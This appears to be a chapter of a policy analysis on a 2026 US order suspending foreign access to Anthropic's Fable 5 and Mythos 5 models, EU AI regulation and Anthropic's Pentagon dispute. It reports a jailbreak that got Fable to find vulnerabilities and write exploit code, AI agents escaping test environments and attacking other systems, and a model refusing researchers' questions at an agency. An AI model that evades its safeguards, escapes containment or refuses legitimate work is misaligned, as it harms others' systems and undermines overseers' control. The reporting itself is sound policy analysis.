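Chip sales to China offer no evidence about whether the United States would refuse a foreign constraint if accepting it would keep a market open. In this case, the United States is deciding whether to sell to a rival. Beijing kept Nvidia's H200 chip out to protect its own industry, and Nvidia could not have regained the market by accepting a safety rule.

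## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The chip controls were aimed mainly at China, but this order applied to every country, including America's NATO allies. The department withdrew it after 18 days.

### From launch to withdrawal

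Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

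Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which required a licence for any "foreign person" anywhere to access the two models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis.

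Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company disagreed with the order, would obey it, and was trying to restore access as soon as possible.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
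|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US institutions, with others to follow |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the approved institutions included major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

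### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's order took the form of an "is-informed" letter. Most export controls are published rules that apply to everyone, but the department uses an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

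The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual support, but knew of no precedent for using it against people from every country.

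The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which applies when a company releases technology or source code. For example, if a company in California gives controlled technical information to a German engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Germany.

Answering a user's question does not fit the deemed-export rule well, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote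 access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But Harvard Law Review doubts that the possibility of distillation makes ordinary use an export, since using software isn't an export just because someone could reconstruct its source code. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the difficulty to export law's assumption that something crosses a border. A frontier model can stay on American servers while people worldwide use it.

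The Next Web (2026) reported that a legal-technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada asked a federal court to cancel the order. The company filed its complaint on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. Anthropic had obeyed within hours despite the doubts about the order's legality, so a government may be able to stop foreign sales for a few weeks even if its legal authority would not hold up in a long court case.

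The government also acted without an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters did not need their formal approval, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer did not settle whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controls on emerging technology, the other ground it had cited. Four House members had already asked about this in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

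The lack of a review also makes the order weaker evidence that the government considered Mythos a decisive weapon. If it had, the Defense Department would probably have had a formal say in who could use Mythos.

### The disagreement about the danger

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Kessler would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments.

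Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that finding them was routine defensive work. It gave the exploit task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, foreigners could already get the capability elsewhere, as they could with encryption software in the 1990s.

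Anthropic had a large financial interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself. But more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals also asked the government to withdraw the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

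The government may have been worried about more than this one demonstration. Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and that Fable is the same model with more safeguards, so officials could reasonably fear that a later jailbreak would expose much more. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern could explain why the order also covered Mythos, although the Amazon report was about Fable.

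Officials apparently tried to persuade Anthropic before issuing the order. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Axios reported that the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the jailbreak.

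Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for that designation "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick addressed his final letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, rather than to Amodei, whom the administration had targeted before.

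Punishment is a less complete explanation because officials also restrained OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, though they did not threaten it with prosecution. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and told the government who they were. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider release, and it had complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

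Both motives may have played a part. To the extent that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, the sales they blocked do not measure how much they valued military advantage.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In the letter that ended the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

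Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for this testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

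Anthropic made this change in less than three weeks by training a separate classifier, and Mythos could keep running with fewer safeguards. This is further evidence that a second version can cost little (*K* in the bargaining model) when a rule requires only a filter. Other rules are harder to meet. Anthropic could not quickly separate its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners also cut off Americans.

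The American government itself used a form of market-access leverage when it made Anthropic's sales conditional on safety changes. The company accepted the changes to get its customers back. The EU can make the same kind of demand, but it can close only its own market, while the American order closed every market.

Anthropic's promises also resemble what a European regulator might ask for. The company agreed to let American officials test its models before release, so it could hardly argue that such testing was impractical. The US government would be more likely than Anthropic to object to European testers, since it might not want foreign officials to examine the models.

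### Europe's dependence and its wait for Mythos

The shutdown began just before the G7 summit in France, which Lutnick attended with President Trump. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos were all American. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) described the same frustration in July, when NATO leaders met in Ankara and the dispute was discussed only informally.

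The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for access.

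The licence requirement was in force for only 18 days of that period. On the day it ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners. Europe's wait after June therefore came from Anthropic's selection of users, informal American influence, or both. An ally could wait months for access even when no export controls formally applied.

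The order arguably did little harm in Europe in the short term. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have built anything important around it. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or use GPT-5.5, and Fable returned less than three weeks later. The drop in quality that Grimm noticed was only an inconvenience.

The loss was probably more serious for those defending computer networks, because no other model matched Mythos at finding flaws. An attacker who found a flaw during the shutdown could exploit it before a defender with a weaker model noticed it. A permanent cut-off would be much worse than an 18-day one, since the gap between the newest models and the substitutes could keep growing.

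The episode may have affected customers more by changing their behaviour than by harming them directly. Spencer Fane advised companies to plan for a model suddenly becoming unavailable and to consider requiring their suppliers to show they could switch to another. Leicht gives importers similar advice, and Washington would find it harder to pressure European customers who followed it.

### Access rules since June

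Ten days before the order, Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who would get a model early. The executive order also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified method for deciding which models the system would cover.

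Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create mandatory licensing for AI models. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not cooperate. Companies that have seen a competitor's product disappear within hours may not regard cooperation as entirely voluntary.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports a senior official as saying that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American. Anthropic did not give AISI the next version of Mythos, Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI had been able to test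 OpenAI's Astra before its release.

British officials played down the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The following month, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

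The November rule on advanced chips did not generally restrict foreigners' use of American models. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. Doubt about BIS's existing authority would also complicate any attempt to turn the June order into a permanent rule.

Some allies have since gained wider access. In November OpenAI announced that it was supplying NATO with advanced models for cyber defence. It already had partnerships with ENISA and with the national cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany and Poland, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, proposed giving Australia priority access and working more closely with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada and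 New Zealand), according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

A system of trusted partners would let the United States keep most of its allied customers while denying its rivals the most dangerous capabilities. It would also give Washington bargaining power. The concern about the South Korean company suggests that Washington might require partners to limit their ties with China. The United States could in principle also ask a partner to relax its AI rules, though nothing about the June order suggests that it did.

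### How the order bears on the argument

The order is good evidence that a government will forgo foreign sales of AI, including sales to allies. No chip control was as broad. But the sacrifice was small because the order lasted only 18 days. The company in the bargaining example earns $65 billion a year, so losing all sales for that long would cost it about $3.2 billion. If strategic defeat would cost the United States $10 trillion, officials could justify that loss if they believed the order reduced the chance of defeat by 0.032 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,100. Anthropic's real loss was probably much smaller, because it kept selling its other models.

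The order does not show that governments persist as losses mount. Lutnick set no end date, so he may have been ready to continue for longer, but he never had to choose between security and a large, lasting loss. He also obtained safety commitments before he withdrew the order. The government may have withdrawn it because the controls had succeeded in changing Anthropic's behaviour, or because complaints from industry, Congress and allies had made the order too awkward to keep. Both probably contributed, but the public record does not show which mattered more.

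Anthropic's conduct supports the premise that a home state can control its companies. It refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, but obeyed once they threatened penalties. It then negotiated every day to get its customers back. This suggests that companies are reluctant to give up foreign markets, and that a state may have to compel them to do so.

No European authority had set a condition that Anthropic or the US government was refusing to meet. European governments wanted the models and could not get them. The order therefore shows that the United States can cut off Europe's access to a frontier model, but not that it would do so to avoid obeying a European rule.

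The September request about British testers came closer to such a conflict, because the White House was intervening between American companies and a foreign government's evaluators. But AISI tests models by voluntary agreement, so the companies broke no British rule by making it wait. The European Commission can fine a company that denies it access to a model. If BIS sent a company another is-informed letter and then refused a licence for the Commission's evaluators, the company would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, unless it took the model off the European market first.

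## AI companies, European rules and military customers

Anthropic cut off its foreign customers in June because the US government threatened it with prosecution. Choices companies make without such a threat are better evidence of whether they share their government's priorities. The table compares five cases in which a company chose to give up customers or withhold a product from them.

| Company and date | Customers it gave up | Stated cost | Reason it gave |
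|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Developers in China | None published | It did not offer its service there |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Companies with majority Chinese ownership, in any country | "Low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue | National security |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The Pentagon and some of its contractors | None published, but its contract was worth up to $200 million | It would not allow certain military uses |
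| Meta, from 2024 | EU users of its open models that handle images | None published | Unpredictable European regulation |
| Apple, 2024–25 | iPhone users in the EU, for about five months | None published | EU competition rules |

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access from 9 July. It probably gave up very little by doing so, because it had never officially sold to them and Microsoft said eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its own cloud service.

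In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving any company more than half owned by firms from countries where it did not sell, chiefly China. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with the state, and that they could help China's armed forces or use distillation to copy its models. An executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue. A loss of $250 million would have been 5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then about $5 billion a year.

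American law did not require Anthropic to exclude customers in China, and in the same year the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip there. Anthropic was therefore stricter than the US government, which supports the prediction that companies will go along with a policy of forgoing sales. It also had a commercial motive, because distilling its models helps competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both excluded customers in the country that Washington fears most, so their decisions are weak evidence about Europe, where the customers are allies and the revenue is probably far larger.

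### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was less cooperative when its own government was the customer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on such uses in its contract and spoke publicly about its concerns.

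On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designation let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with different results.

The California court ruled for Anthropic in August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The judge found no meaningful threat from Anthropic's products and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A permanent injunction now prevents the department from using it.

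The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The court considered it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had found.

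The two courts also disagreed about the motive for the order. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority in Washington concluded that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a specific contract term and had nothing to do with the company's public statements on AI safety.

Anthropic is contesting the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the second designation stays in force meanwhile. The department had set a deadline of 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine how the department's relations with AI developers have influenced its purchases.

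This is evidence against the premise that a home state can make its companies act as it wishes. The department could stop buying from Anthropic and make others stop too, but after more than six months of pressure the company had not given up its limits. In June the Commerce Department got what it wanted within hours, because it only had to forbid something. Governments find it harder to make a company supply a product on terms it rejects.

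But the dispute also supports the argument about AI in another way, because the department preferred to lose a leading model rather than let an outsider decide how it could use the model in war. If it would not accept such limits from an American company, it would hardly accept them from the European Commission. However, the department could do without the model because it had contracts with three of Anthropic's competitors. If every developer had insisted on the same limits, as they might under a law that bound them all, the department would have had much more to lose by refusing.

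The ruling could also affect how companies respond to European rules. Anthropic had built a separate version of its model, ClaudeGov, for the government, which dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate this version after delivery. The court still upheld the designation, partly because Anthropic had trained the model. On that reasoning, the Pentagon might also exclude a model that its developer had trained to refuse certain requests because of European law. A company that wanted both the Pentagon and European customers would have to leave the European restrictions out of the military version's training, which is feasible if it adds them late in training.

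If a company could keep only one of the two customers, Europe would usually be worth more than the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract's $200 million ceiling is under 2% of the $13 billion in yearly European sales in the bargaining example. The Pentagon influences AI companies more through its power over contractors, and through the possibility that another department will use export controls, than through what it buys.

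### Compliance and delay in Europe

In Europe, most of the leading developers have chosen to comply. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models.

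Meta and Google both criticised the EU's AI code. GZERO's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* quotes Joel Kaplan of Meta, who called its requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible", and Kent Walker of Google, who called the code a "step in the wrong direction". Google later signed it, and Arab48, a news site, reported in October 2026 that the Commission's list of signatories also included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies have an interest in exaggerating the burden of a rule while regulators are still writing it, so signing is better evidence of the burden than the earlier complaints.

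Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It stayed in the European market and must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. xAI signed only the safety chapter and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The safety chapter is the part closest to military concerns, because it asks developers to evaluate dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft. If companies resisted European rules for military reasons, xAI would more likely have rejected that chapter and accepted the one on copyright.

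Some companies have kept products out of Europe for reasons that had little to do with weapons. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. Its main difficulty was privacy law, which limited its use of Europeans' posts for training. Its licences for later multimodal models also excluded European users. But Meta gave these models away, so it lost almost no direct revenue by withholding them. In the bargaining model's terms, *V* was close to zero, so even a small compliance cost made withdrawal worthwhile.

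Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones in 2024, arguing that EU competition rules could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. It still thought the market worth serving, and released the features there in the spring of 2025, about five months after their American release.

In 2023 Italy's privacy authority obtained changes from OpenAI by threatening its access to a much smaller market. On 31 March the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes were a small burden on OpenAI and did not reduce the model's capabilities.

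In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. No frontier developer has left the EU since, although the Commission can now enforce the rules on their models. This is evidence against the broad claim that European regulation drives AI companies away, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a costly rule, because the Commission has not yet imposed one.

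### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models within weeks of gaining them in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two groups of requests. In the first, the office asked developers about security, testing by outside experts, and how they monitored models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

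The office titled these letters "Simple request for information", but Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, and a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Some recipients were Chinese, so in this case a European rule also applied to some of the American companies' foreign competitors.

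On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said both companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

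The companies had answered the first requests, and neither they nor the US government had publicly refused to cooperate. Their answers must describe the security measures and failures of their most advanced models. A government that regarded those models as decisive weapons might have wanted to keep this information from foreign officials. But the Commission asked only for information, not changes to any model, so Washington had little reason to intervene.

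By early December the Commission had not announced any fines on developers of general-purpose models or any orders to withdraw a model. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. In an interview reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggested that some companies' warnings about their own systems could be marketing. She added that companies should not put systems they call very dangerous on the market.

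### Three reasons for restraint

The Commission may have held back because it feared American retaliation, because it wanted to keep access to American models, or because many Europeans wanted simpler rules. These explanations are hard to separate, since each would lead to lighter regulation.

In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) reports that President Trump called the fine illegal, spoke of opening a trade investigation, and threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed it. The administration has also accused European digital laws of censorship. These complaints concern American companies' profits and free speech rather than military power. A government can threaten trade retaliation over ordinary commercial disputes, so these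 threats do not show that the administration regards AI as a decisive military asset.

In early 2025 the Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, and GZERO thought American criticism might have contributed. But the Commission fined Google despite earlier American objections to its digital rules, began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on schedule, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic a second time after the tariff threat. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December, the day a new EU ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images took effect, the Commission also sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about such tools on their services. American threats have evidently not stopped enforcement, though they may have made it more cautious.

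The clearest retreat was on high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or help control borders. The duties on these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and guidelines were ready. It said its main aim was to make European technology more competitive. It was unclear how much the Trump administration's lobbying had mattered, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans and Europe agree it's time to make life easier*. The delay became law in July 2026, and the National Law Review gave the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

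Europe's own wish to simplify its rules explains this delay better than American pressure does. The duties apply to many European manufacturers, banks and employers, and the standards needed to comply were late. American developers of frontier models gained less from the delay because their main obligations stayed in place. If the US government had dictated the change, it would probably have sought relief first from the rules on general-purpose models and online platforms. American pressure may still have helped the Europeans who already wanted a delay.

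There is less direct evidence that the Commission has held back to keep access to American models. It would have reason to, because ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, and an order to withdraw a frontier model would take it away from European companies and network defenders. Officials have also talked increasingly about dependence. *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session* (Bracy, 2026) described a shift in Europe from regulating AI towards technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign suppliers. But Virkkunen has said that companies should not sell very dangerous systems, which suggests that the Commission is not afraid to lose them.

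The Commission may also be following its usual procedure. It had held its new powers for only four months by December, and a cautious regulator normally gathers evidence before imposing a fine that a company could challenge in court. A better test will come if an investigation finds a serious fault in a leading American model and the Commission has to decide whether to restrict it.

### Whether a leading laboratory would move

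A company that disagreed with its home government could in theory move to Europe and put itself under European law. Some Europeans proposed this for Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, argues that such a move would not happen, mainly because of computing power and capital.

At the time, about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming into use for Anthropic at a single American project, with more chips from Google and another data-centre deal. The EU's public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI chips in total, roughly a seventeenth as many. Europe planned larger sites, but Leicht did not expect its "AI gigafactories" to operate before 2028. If Anthropic moved abroad and kept using its American data centres, the US government could restrict its remote access to them because it would be a foreign company. The government could also block chip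 exports to Anthropic's new host country.

Anthropic also needed investors. It hoped to list its shares before OpenAI did, and moving to Europe would have delayed the listing and put it on a smaller stock market. Leicht adds that the company believed the next few years of AI development would be decisive, so it was unlikely to accept even a temporary setback against its competitors. A public European offer could harm Anthropic, because the administration could portray the company as disloyal.

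The European effort has grown since, but not enough to change this conclusion. The EU now plans seven gigafactories and is raising about €30 billion for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That is far less than Meta spends on chips in a year. If Leicht is right, the United States controls its AI companies partly by controlling what they need to operate, so its authority does not depend only on whether export law covers the use of a model.

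Leicht recommends that allies attract part of a company's business instead, through government contracts, investment, lower taxes and faster permission to build data centres. He would also let companies that expand in allied countries train their models under copyright and privacy rules at least as liberal as the American ones. An ally that hosted a company's data centre could enforce the promise of access that Leicht recommends by shutting the centre down if the company broke its promise. He thinks even a country with a modest share of the world's computing power could cause serious disruption by switching it off.

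Leicht's plan would give Europe leverage that does not depend on its customers. In return, Europe would have to relax some rules it might want to enforce, and as the host it would still need American chips. Leicht accepts that the US government should still be able to set some limits on what technology moves abroad. His plan could make a sudden loss of access less likely, but it would not free an American company to follow a European rule against the US government's wishes.

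### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Leicht's description of a company unwilling to fall behind seems at odds with what AI companies have said since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Musk endorsed the essay, according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

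These positions are consistent if the companies fear falling behind more than slowing down. Suppose two developers are three months apart and both halve their speed. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's present level, but the leader stays ahead. If only the leader slows down, the follower soon overtakes it. Amodei's commitments fit this reasoning. Anthropic promised on its own to admit outside evaluators, which puts it at little disadvantage, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

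The companies therefore appear willing to accept even limits on development if those limits also bind their rivals. This matters for the argument that the AI race will lead companies to resist foreign limits. A European rule that applied equally to all the American developers would leave their ranking unchanged, and some of them might welcome it. But it would only partly meet their condition, because it would not bind every Chinese rival.

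There are reasons to discount what the companies say. A general slowdown would suit the current leaders by making it harder for others to catch up. Companies also give up nothing by supporting a slowdown until somebody proposes a binding agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted it with the EU's approach. Signing such an accord, or a law's voluntary code, is much easier than delaying a model that could earn billions.

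Amodei went further in late November with another essay that called for slower development and new legislation, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. If Congress acted on such proposals, companies would have to show whether they still supported limits once those limits became enforceable.

### Europe's renewed push for a global agreement

European leaders saw the companies' position as an opportunity. Days after Amodei's September essay, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, also called for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). France proposed a new G7 working group to coordinate safety evaluations and share information about AI risks and incidents. The Trump administration blocked the plan, according to Echikson and Bologa. No market access depended on the American answer,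 so the United States lost nothing by refusing. But the refusal shows that the administration resists even shared testing arrangements with allies.

The EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Brussels hoped that a deal had become more attainable, according to the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). The idea already had some support in Washington, where House Democrats had circulated a letter in September asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026).

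The election may help Europe more by changing American law than by producing a treaty. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. If American law required these measures, a similar European rule would cost AI companies little extra, and the US government could hardly object that it slowed them down. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about what to require. Trump also keeps his powers over trade and foreign policy, so many Europeans remained cautious.

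On 1 December several EU ministers called for international cooperation on AI safety. Hungary proposed the most ambitious plan, in which a team of EU experts would join AI projects during development and testing. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team could slow or stop work on models it considered dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, compared the plan with Amodei's proposals for outside experts but said voluntary promises were not enough. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

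A team with the power to stop training would limit development, and under the bargaining model this is the kind of limit the United States has the most reason to refuse. Anthropic has already agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, so it might object less to the team's presence than to its power to stop a project. The US government would probably object to both, since in September it was reluctant to let even British testers have new models first.
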